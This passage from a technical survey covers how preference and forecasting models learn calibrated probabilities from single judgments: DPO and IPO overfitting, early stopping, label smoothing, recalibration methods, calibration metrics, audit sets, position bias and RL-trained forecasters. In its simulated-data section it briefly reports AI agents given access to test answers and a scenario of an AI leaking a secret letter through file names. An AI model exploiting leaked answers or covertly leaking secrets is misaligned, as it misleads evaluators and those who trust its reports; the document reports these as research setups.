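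Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces log loss with a squared error:

(h − 1/(2β))² if the person prefers A, and (h + 1/(2β))² if the person prefers B.

With β = 0.1, one judgment for A pulls h toward 5 but not past it. In an artificial example with a few fixed options, DPO overfitted and IPO didn't, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

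IPO is the Brier score in another form. If we define the prediction as p = 1/2 + βh, both cases of the loss become (p − y)²/β², where y is 1 if the person prefers A. When the share q of judgments on similar pairs that favor A is 70%, the best prediction is p = 0.7, or h = 2 if β = 0.1. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target gap for every pair, easy or hard. That is true of each recorded comparison, but the average target over many judgments depends on q.

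IPO therefore limits the damage from memorization but doesn't prevent memorization. A network that memorizes one vote for A reaches h = 5, which corresponds to p = 1. The language model stays closer to the reference model than under DPO, but the learned rate is just as wrong.

IPO has other limits. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers could become a thousand times less likely without changing h. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example in which DPO and IPO both ranked two of three answers in the wrong order when one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two pairs had five each. This didn't happen when every pair had ten comparisons.

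DPO can also be badly overconfident on new pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested it on held-out pairs of equally good translations. A model trained only on clear preferences gave most of these ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Memorization may not be the whole cause, since the training data contained no ties, but anyone who drops ties before training runs the same risk.

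### When to stop training

The first countermeasure is to stop training when the average proper score on held-out judgments is best. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out log loss rises, training has gone too far. For example, if predictions for items with q = 0.7 drift from 0.7 to 0.99, the expected log loss rises from 0.611 to 1.39, while accuracy doesn't change.

A proper score on held-out data is a good guide even with one judgment per item. In Liu and colleagues' five versions of the face task, the Brier score correlated across methods with the squared error against the true risks at 0.79 to 0.996.

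Smaller errors take more held-out judgments to detect. For items with q = 0.7, predicting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected log loss by 0.154, and 200 judgments measure this difference with a standard error of 0.044. Distinguishing a prediction of 0.75 from 0.7 at two standard errors takes about 1,300 judgments. Judgments from the same person or conversation should all be in the training set or all be held out. Otherwise, the model may score well on held-out items by recognizing the person.

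### Regularization and averaging

Sometimes the held-out score starts to worsen before the model has learned real differences between items. If training stops then, the model misses those differences. Regularization, which discourages extreme or complicated fits, can help. Common forms include penalizing large parameter values and training fewer parameters.

Label smoothing, another way to keep a network from fitting individual judgments, replaces labels of 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning without smoothing, which trains a model to follow requests, made calibration significantly worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same in every language it tested. Smoothing reduced the resulting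 overconfidence, though Huang and colleagues identified settings where it helped much less.

Smoothing biases estimates of preference rates in a known way. If the smoothed labels are 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, the best prediction for a true preference rate q is 0.9q + 0.05, which is 0.68 for q = 0.7 and 0.905 for q = 0.95. A developer can undo this bias by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9. But a network that has memorized the labels predicts 0.95 and 0.05, and the same correction turns these predictions back into 1 and 0. Smoothing therefore limits how extreme predictions become without making them more informative.

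Pulling predictions toward one half is especially risky when most rates are near 0 or 1. In Liu and colleagues' results for the rarer disease, penalizing confident predictions raised the squared error from 0.0040 to 0.0118.

Xie and colleagues instead pull predictions toward those of an early, well-calibrated version of the same model. This method doesn't assume the rates are near one half. On the science questions, it reduced the calibration error from 17.2% to 7.5%. A second penalty, based on the early model's internal features, reduced the error to 3.6%, with an accuracy of 80.9%. Their main comparisons omit temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a developer could get from temperature scaling alone, without retraining.

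Averaging several models' predictions helps when training runs that differ only in their random starting point disagree about the same items. For any item, the models' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. If five models predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for an item with q = 0.7, their average squared error is 0.02, while their average prediction is 0.7 and has zero error.

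Averaging models can't remove an error they all share, and it takes several times as much computation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, averaging more than halved the squared error when the risk was age/100 but raised it for the rarer disease.

### Recalibration with held-out judgments

Recalibration adjusts the outputs of a trained model. It is useful when the predictions rank items well but are consistently too high, too low or too extreme. For example, only 70% of the held-out items with predictions near 0.95 may have been judged "yes". One judgment per item is enough to fit the adjustment, but the items should be ones the model didn't train on, since a model that has memorized its training labels looks perfectly calibrated on them.

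Temperature scaling changes each prediction to σ(z/T), where z is the logit and T is chosen to minimize log loss on the held-out judgments. A T of about 3.5 turns 0.95 into 0.7 and 0.05 into 0.3. About 100 judgments can be enough for a rough correction, because a rate of 0.7 estimated from that many judgments has a standard error of about 0.05. Temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a judge that generally favors the first answer it reads.

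Platt scaling can correct that, because it also adds a constant. The new prediction is σ(az + b), where a and b are chosen to minimize log loss. Platt scaling needs slightly more data than temperature scaling, but a few hundred judgments are usually plenty.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of predictions that never decreases as the original predictions increase, without assuming a formula. Suppose five held-out items, sorted by their original predictions, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With so few labels, three of the predictions are again 0 or 1, so isotonic regression can itself memorize single judgments. Scikit-learn's user guide advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 labels.

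Venn-Abers prediction shows how uncertain a calibrated probability is. For each new item, it runs isotonic regression twice, once with the item added to the held-out data as a no and once as a yes. If the item falls in a pool of ten others with seven yeses, the two results are 7/11 = 0.64 and 8/11 = 0.73. With 70 yeses among 100, they are 0.69 and 0.70. The two results, p₀ and p₁, are commonly combined into a single probability, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.67 for the smaller pool and is never exactly 0 or 1. The method needs about as much data as isotonic regression to be precise, but when data is scarce, the two results are far apart. The gap between them reflects uncertainty about the pool's average, so an individual item's q(x) can lie far outside it.

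None of these methods can correct a wrong ordering, because they never move a higher prediction below a lower one. If a model predicts 0.8 for items with q = 0.6 and 0.6 for equally many items with q = 0.8, the best they can do is predict 0.7 for both. Equal predictions also remain equal, so recalibration can't separate a 60% preference from a 90% one after normalized rewards have pushed both predictions to 0.99. Developers should therefore choose the training run and stopping point with the best held-out score before recalibrating.

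### What 100 labels can correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how much recalibration improves with more labels. Their automated judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer, trained to assign a probability to each option in a question. The main task was to predict whether other models' answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following were correct. They compared the judge with the ordinary answer probabilities of the language model it was built on and with a separate reward model, recalibrating all three with the same labels.

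With 100 labels, the judge had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.222 for the ordinary answer probabilities and 0.217 for the reward model. With 1,600 labels, the judge improved only to 0.179. Even without any labels, it did better than the other two with 1,600. It did better because it gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one about 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, however, the reward model was clearly better than the judge with the same number of labels. Choosing a model suited to the task therefore mattered more than collecting another 1,500 labels for recalibration.

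The labels used for calibration should also come from the same kind of item that the network will judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to math problems, which gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56. This adjustment turns a prediction of 0.7 into 0.58 and one of 0.9 into 0.85. On code, it reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.162 to 0.142, while fitting on 100 labels from code reduced it to 0.090. For the ordinary answer probabilities, the adjustment fitted on math made calibration worse in all four other subjects.

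A change in difficulty within one subject can cause the same problem. The researchers used the recalibrated judge as the reward for training a small model on math. Over 25,600 of that model's answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074. In a separate run on problems the small model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about 89% of the time, so recalibration can fix this error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this.

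## Checking the learned rates

A developer can check a trained model by comparing its predictions with judgments held out from training. One held-out judgment per item is enough to test calibration and to compare two models. Measuring how far the predictions are from individual items' true rates requires several judgments per item, or simulated data.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

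Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 400 held-out items. If 0.7 is right on average, the share of yes judgments has a standard error of √(0.21/400), about 0.023, so its 95% margin is about 0.045. Any share between 0.655 and 0.745 is consistent with the prediction. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 2,000 items.

A reliability diagram repeats this check across the full range of predictions. It groups items into bins by prediction, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of yes judgments in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, while an overconfident model's points lie above it on the left and below it on the right. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model has a 40% chance that at least one point falls outside its 95% margin. Using 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96 reduces this chance to about 5%, and the margin for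 400 items at 0.7 becomes 0.064.

The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number:

Σ (share of items in the bin) × |average prediction − share of yes|, summed over the bins.

For example, a model predicts 0.3 for 500 items, 0.7 for 400 and 0.9 for 100, and the shares of yes judgments in these groups are 0.36, 0.66 and 0.80. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.056.

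Noise inflates the expected calibration error, because bins whose shares are too high by chance don't cancel bins whose shares are too low. If a model predicts every rate exactly for 1,000 items with true rates close to 0.7, its error should be 0, but it averages 0.012 with one bin, 0.037 with ten equal bins and 0.082 with fifty. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the inflation can differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons.

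Wide bins can hide errors. If a model predicts 0.65 for items where the rate is 0.75, and 0.75 for an equal number of items where the rate is 0.65, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 shows no gap between the average prediction and the average rate.

A simple correction exists for the squared gap. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, subtract the part that noise contributes on average. For a bin with n single judgments, average prediction p̄ and share of yes ȳ, the corrected value is

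(p̄ − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

With 100 items, an average prediction of 0.7 and a share of 0.76, the corrected squared gap is 0.0036 − 0.0018 = 0.0018, about half the uncorrected value. It can be negative when the true gap is small. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* found no such formula for the absolute gap and estimates the inflation by simulation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often.

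Correcting for noise doesn't remove the need to choose bins. Smoothing methods replace the bins with a weighted average over nearby predictions, but *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that someone then has to choose how wide a range counts as nearby. One such method, smooth ECE, chooses the width automatically.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the inflation by splitting the held-out data. It fits a recalibration curve on one part and uses it only to guess whether each prediction in the other part is too high or too low. If the guess is "too high", the item contributes p − y. Otherwise it contributes y − p. For example, if a model predicts 0.8 for items with a true rate of 0.7, each item contributes 0.1 on average when the guess is right and −0.1 when it is wrong. Wrong guesses can therefore only lower the expected result, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0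 on average.

The test used the predictions of 176 real classifiers, with labels redrawn from known rates so that the true calibration error could be calculated. Most methods that fit and evaluated on the same data overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of draws, while the versions that used separate data did so in 13% to 34%. The new method's median estimate was 84% of the true error. However, ordinary binning with equal-sized bins was about as accurate in the yes-or-no case, and methods without the split were better at ranking models by absolute error. Splitting the data is therefore most useful for deciding whether a model is miscalibrated at all.

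### Calibration as a goal

A constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated without telling items apart, as in the blunder-and-tone example. In a less extreme case from Li and colleagues' results, untrained Gemma with reasoning had about the same calibration error as the best trained judge but a squared error about 40% higher.

On a finite sample, a constant prediction can look better calibrated than the true rates. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the items' true rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If each distinct prediction gets its own bin, a model that reports the true rates has one item per bin, so every observed share is 0 or 1 and differs from the prediction by at least 1/3. A model that always predicts 0.5 has one large bin, where the gap is close to 0.

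Wider bins shrink this advantage but don't remove it. With 1,000 such items and ten bins of equal width, the average calibration error is about 0.025 for the true rates and 0.013 for a constant prediction of 0.5. A constant 0.51, which isn't calibrated, gets 0.015. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the standard binned or smoothed measures, whatever the outcomes. Selecting models by these measures therefore favors those that distinguish less between items.

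A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true rates gives the lowest expected error. The squared binned error isn't truthful because each bin adds roughly the same amount of noise. If the average judgment variance is v, dividing n items into k bins adds about kv/n to the expected error, so a model can reduce that error by making predictions that fall into fewer bins.

The researchers' solution, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

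1. Choose a boundary between 0 and 1, and split the items into those with predictions below it and the rest.
2. Add up p − y over the items on each side, and square each sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

Step 3 divides by the same number wherever the boundary falls. The variances of independent judgments add up, so the noise is always v/n in total, and moving items between bins no longer helps. The expected error is

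(the same calculation with q in place of y) + (1/n²) Σ q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the predictions, and the first is 0 if they equal the true rates.

Suppose 1,000 items all have q = 0.7, and a model predicts 0.6 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. The boundary separates the halves with probability 0.2. When it does, the two sums average −50 and 50, which adds 0.2 × (50² + 50²)/1,000² = 0.001 to the expected error. Noise adds 0.00021, so the expected error is 0.00121, compared with 0.00021 for predicting 0.7 for every item.

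This measure removes the reason to misreport but barely rewards informative predictions. For 1,000 randomly drawn items with rates between 1/3 and 2/3, predicting the true rates gives an expected error of 0.000241, and predicting 0.5 for every item gives 0.000250. A developer still needs a proper score to tell these two sets of predictions apart. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends diagrams that show calibration together with sharpness, which is how well the predictions separate items with different rates.

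Ordinary binning also becomes truthful for the squared error if every bin holds the same number of items and ties are broken at random. All these guarantees assume independent judgments. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) studies outcomes that arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier ones. When there are more than two possible answers, such as A, B or tie, applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to the model's confidence in its top answer does not give a truthful measure, as *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows.

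### Comparing two models

Suppose every item has q = 0.7, one model always predicts 0.7, and another always predicts 0.8. The second model's Brier score is lower by 0.05 when the sampled judgment is yes and higher by 0.15 when it is no. On average, the first model's score is better by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, but the per-item gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, about 0.092.

To detect this gap with 80% power at the 5% level, a developer needs

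(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.092²/0.01², or about 660 items.

80% power means the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five, and the 5% level means it shows a gap between equally good models one time in twenty. Detecting smaller errors takes many more items. The test would need about 2,600 items if the second model predicted 0.75, and about 16,500 if it predicted 0.72.

Both models should predict the same items so that most of the random variation in the judgments cancels. With a separate random sample for each model, the same test would need about 8,600 items per model. Several judgments from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. If each person supplies five judgments and the score gaps within a person have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of items rises from 660 to about 920.

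Subtracting one Brier score from another cancels the judgment variance, but a single score still includes it. A score of 0.21 may therefore be perfect or poor, depending on how much people disagree.

A developer could estimate the unavoidable part of the error from the labels of similar items. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such nearest-neighbor methods on simulated data, where the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve was known. The estimates were often too high, even with 4,000 items. Collecting two judgments per item gives a much more direct estimate of the judgment variance.

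### What an audit set adds

An audit set contains several people's judgments of each item, and two are enough to estimate the squared error. If y₁ and y₂ are independent judgments of an item with rate q, the expected value of

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

is (p − q)², because each factor averages to p − q. A single product is a very noisy estimate and can be negative, but the average over many items is close to the model's mean squared error against the true rates.

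The earlier mixture of 500 blunders (q = 0.9) and 500 differences in tone (q = 0.5) illustrates this. If a model predicts 0.7 for all of them, the products are:

| Pair of judgments | Product for p = 0.7 | Expected items if all have q = 0.7 | Expected items in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.09 | 490 | 530 |
| One yes, one no | −0.21 | 420 | 340 |
| Both no | 0.49 | 90 | 130 |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.04 |

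The average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, which is exactly how far the model is from every item's rate.

With m judgments per item and a share ȳ of yes, averaging the products over all pairs gives

(p − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).

Mimori and colleagues give a form of this estimator that works for any number of possible answers. If nine of ten people say yes and the model predicts 0.7, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03.

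Without the correction, a good model's measured error is too high. Mimori and colleagues tested a perfect predictor on simulated items with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Comparing its predictions directly with the vote shares would give an average squared error of 0.083 with two judgments per item and 0.033 with five. The corrected estimates were much closer to the true error of 0.

Collecting several judgments per item is much more useful in an audit set than in training. Suppose true rates are near 0.7 and a model's estimate for every item is off by 0.1, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 3,600 items with two judgments each (roughly 7,100 judgments in total), 380 items with five (1,900) or 95 items with ten (950). A set of 95 items could easily miss a rare type of item on which the model is badly wrong, so a few hundred items with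 five to ten judgments each is a reasonable compromise.

The judges must be independent draws from the target population. If one person supplies both judgments, the average product also includes the variation in people's own rates. If each person's opinion never varied, a perfect prediction of 0.7 would appear to have a squared error of 0.21. The choice of population matters too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measured automated judges against separate pools of annotators and found that the pools disagreed greatly about individual items, and small leaderboards can hide this disagreement.

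Collecting a few ratings on a scale is an alternative to collecting many yes-or-no judgments. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) compared the two for judging how one sentence relates to another. Two or three ratings per item of how likely a sentence was to be true gave the same ranking of five models as 100 categorical labels per item. But the paper's lower bound on the calibration error, derived from such ratings, was far below the actual error, for example 8.4 instead of 14.4 for the best model. Ratings therefore seem better for ranking models than for measuring how far off they are. Using ratings for preferences is harder still, because how strongly one person prefers an answer isn't the share of people who prefer it.

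### Subgroups and disagreement

A model can be calibrated overall but predict too high a rate for programming questions and too low a rate for poetry. A developer can check this by comparing the average prediction with the share of yes judgments in each subgroup, using one judgment per example. The same check works for subgroups of judges if the data include who judged each example.

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 50 subgroups, two or three will fall outside their 95% margins. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a margin of 3.3 standard errors, or 0.075 for a subgroup of 400 items with a predicted probability of 0.7. Dai and colleagues measured the largest error over as many as 53 overlapping subgroups, each divided into ten bins. They found an error above zero at every sample size they tried, even when they tested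 the true probabilities.

An audit set can also show whether the model predicts the right amount of disagreement. A prediction of p for an item implies that two people will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the model predicts 0.9 for a group of items, it implies that 18% of pairs will disagree, so it is overconfident if 42% do. If fewer pairs disagree than the model implies, as in the blunder-and-tone mixture, the model has probably failed to separate clear items from contested ones.

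It also helps to measure errors separately for contested and nearly unanimous items. Baan and colleagues recommend item-level measures for this, including a comparison of how spread out the predicted and human distributions are. The votes used to sort the items shouldn't also be used to score the predictions. If 1,000 items all have q = 0.7 and ten votes each, about 28 will be unanimous yeses by chance, and a correct prediction of 0.7 will look 0.3 too low for them. Sorting by five of the votes and scoring with the other five avoids this.

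### Swapped answer order

Swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change the model's predicted share of people who prefer a given answer. The developer can test this without human judgments by asking the model about each pair in both orders and comparing the two probabilities for the same answer.

The size of this effect varies greatly. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models on 1,200 pairs each. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that the order hardly affected the 2026 language models they tested but did affect all eight of their typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text.

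Counting reversed verdicts is a crude measure because a move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts, while a move from 0.95 to 0.65, a much larger error in the rate, doesn't. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also measure the change in probability and compare it with the change between two identical requests.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) applied this kind of test to Jev, a typed decision model, on pairs of political statements. Repeating identical requests moved the probability by 0.012 on average. In one study, the order of the statements shifted the probability by 0.036 toward the second statement and reversed 8.8% of verdicts. In another, the order reversed 8.5% of verdicts, but the average shift was only 0.003, presumably because shifts in opposite directions canceled out. Reports should therefore include the average absolute shift too.

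Averaging the model's predictions over both orders removes a consistent preference for one position. People can have this preference too, so the order should be random when they judge. Their rate is then an average over both orders, like the model's.

Other irrelevant changes can have larger effects. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and that good calibration didn't protect against such biases. A model can be well calibrated on ordinary items and still predict poorly when an answer has a feature that those items rarely contain. For a model of population preferences, though, a changed prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because people may dislike an angry answer too. The developer would need human judgments of the rewritten answers to check whether the new predictions are accurate.

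### Simulated data with known rates

In a simulation, the developer sets the true rates, gives the model one random label per item and measures the model's error against those rates. The earlier experiments with collisions and disease risks worked this way.

Dai and colleagues built three simulated worlds in which a short text describes a case but leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome. In one, an AI system may have leaked a secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in a random file name, and it does so half the time. The text gives a range of m letters that contains the secret. If the letter at that position lies in the range, the probability of a leak is

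1/(1 + m/26) = 26/(26 + m),

because a leak always produces such a letter and chance does so m times in 26. With eight letters, the probability is 0.765.

When the true probabilities are known, researchers can check whether more data helps. With 50 labeled examples in the prompt instead of none, Jev's KL divergence from the true probabilities fell from 0.248 to 0.203 in a world about peer review, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The researchers also gave some AI agents access to the test answers. These agents could reach perfect accuracy on the recorded outcomes, but their average accuracy measured against the true probabilities remained below the best achievable.

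A simulation is useful for finding mistakes in the loss, the reward or the code. If a training method can't recover known rates from clean simulated labels, it is unlikely to recover people's preferences. Success is weaker evidence that it will work with real judges, because they are less regular and the useful features are harder to find.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
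|---|---|---|
| Predictions pile up near 0 and 1, while accuracy stays the same | Reward normalization, or a reward for accuracy alone | Retrain without dividing by the standard deviation, or with a proper score, and compare Brier scores on the same held-out items |
| Training loss falls while held-out log loss rises | The model is memorizing individual judgments | Compare its scores at earlier stopping points |
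| Predictions rank items well but are too high, too low or too extreme | Overconfidence, or items of a new type or difficulty | Fit Platt scaling on a few hundred new judgments and score it on others |
| Calibration error changes a lot with the number of bins | Too few judgments per bin | Draw labels from the model's own predictions and see how large the error is by chance |
| Calibration looks good, but the audit set shows a large squared error | The model treats different items as alike | Compare the predicted and observed shares of split pairs |
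| Nearly all predictions are the same | Training stopped too early, the input lacks useful features, or the developer selected for low calibration error | Compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction |
| Held-out results are good, but new judges give different rates | The original judges don't represent the population | Compare rates by group of judges, then reweight |
| One kind of item is consistently off | Different people judged that kind, or it has few labels | Collect new judgments of it from randomly chosen people |
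| Swapping the answers changes the probability | Position bias | Compare the change with that from identical repeated requests |
| The score is better than judgment variance allows | Test answers, or judgments by the same people, leaked into training | Score the model on new judgments from new people |
| The model fails on simulated data with known rates | An improper reward, or an error in the code | Calculate the expected reward for several predictions and check that it peaks at q |

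## What training on one-time events has shown

Event forecasting is the strictest case of learning from one judgment per item, because nobody can collect a second outcome. We can therefore check a forecaster's probabilities only across many events.

An event's probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate may have a 50% chance given what people know in March and an 80% chance after good polls in October. Both forecasts can be correct, even though they are scored against the same single outcome.

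### Feedback and human forecasters

People can learn to give calibrated probabilities from single outcomes if they see enough of them. The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, and its forecasters soon learn whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that US weather forecasters could give "reliable" (calibrated) probabilities for rain and for daily temperature extremes.

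Forecasters of politics and disease get slower feedback but can also do well. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a multi-year geopolitical forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The project gave some of them online training in using base rates, averaging several predictions and avoiding overconfidence. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones each year.

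*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* measured a crowd's calibration with Murphy's reliability score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The score was 0.0015 when predictions were grouped in steps of five percentage points, which means a typical gap of about 0.04. It was 0.0043 with one-point steps, probably because smaller groups are noisier.

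Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, doctors in training received the correct diagnosis after each difficult case but didn't become better calibrated. They had little to learn from, since they saw only about a dozen cases, and a rate of 0.7 estimated from twelve outcomes has a standard error of 0.13.

Telling good forecasters apart also takes many outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems in its tournaments. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question, a gap large enough that 93 questions were sufficient to show the professionals were better. In spring 2026, it trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. If that gap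 is real, confirming it would take about 1,700 questions.

### Training on 10,000 market questions

Turtel and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn from such outcomes too. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. For each of the 10,000 Polymarket questions, they picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second set of runs, they added about 100,000 questions that software had generated and resolved.

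The researchers compared standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward. Unreadable forecasts got the lowest possible Brier reward. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

The runs failed in different ways. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched into Chinese or wrote gibberish. For the larger runs, the researchers added penalties for foreign-language text, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

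The test had 1,265 later questions. Both trained models in the table used the larger training set. The ReMax result combines seven sampled forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
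| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model and closed about 40% of the gap to the market price. The ReMax forecasts beat those of o1, a much larger model and one of the strongest at the time, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Training ReMax on the 10,000 real questions alone produced most of the improvement, with a Brier score of 0.199. The measured calibration errors overstate the miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average measured error of about 0.03 on a test of this size with ten bins.

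Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For every question, the model bought one share of "yes" if its probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for costs. Each share paid $1 if it was right. Trading on the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on $433 of purchases, compared with $54 on $428 for the version of GRPO without the division and a profit of $39 for o1.

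A forecaster can profit this way while being less accurate than the market. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60 and the model predicts 0.90. Measured against the true probability, the model's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.01, but buying "yes" at 0.51 earns 9 cents on average. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with a price between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, while it did no better than chance when prices were close to 0% or 100%.

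The $13 advantage over o1 is weak evidence. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, chance alone would give the difference in profit a standard deviation of about $14. The simulation also assumes that a trader could always buy at the last quoted price plus a cent.

### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets have few questions compared with the data language models usually train on. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 248,321 news articles into more questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. After filtering, the team trained OpenForecaster-8B on the remaining 52,183 questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model states an answer and the probability that it is right.

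One variant of the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues adds a second point for a right answer, because RLCR gives almost no incentive to guess on hard questions. If the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward under RLCR is 0.05² = 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 gives 0. A model trained with RLCR answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The extra point raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The best confidence to state is still 5%, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

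On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. The trained model's stated confidence also became better calibrated on standard tests of facts and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. But training only on short-answer questions didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added some yes-or-no questions to the training data.

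### Several forecasts of one event

Both experiments gave the model its evidence and scored one forecast per event. Ye and colleagues instead trained AlphaBet, an agent built on GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates. On each date, it can search an archive of news published by then, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. All of these forecasts are scored against the eventual outcome.

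The training data had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 event-date pairs. The two tests, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, cover March to May 2026. The Brier scores below use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so they aren't comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Accuracy | FutureX Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
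| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Training on a thousand events made the agent about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first test, but it remained well behind the prediction market's crowd. Judging by the average log scores, the agent typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability the crowd did, up from about half before training.

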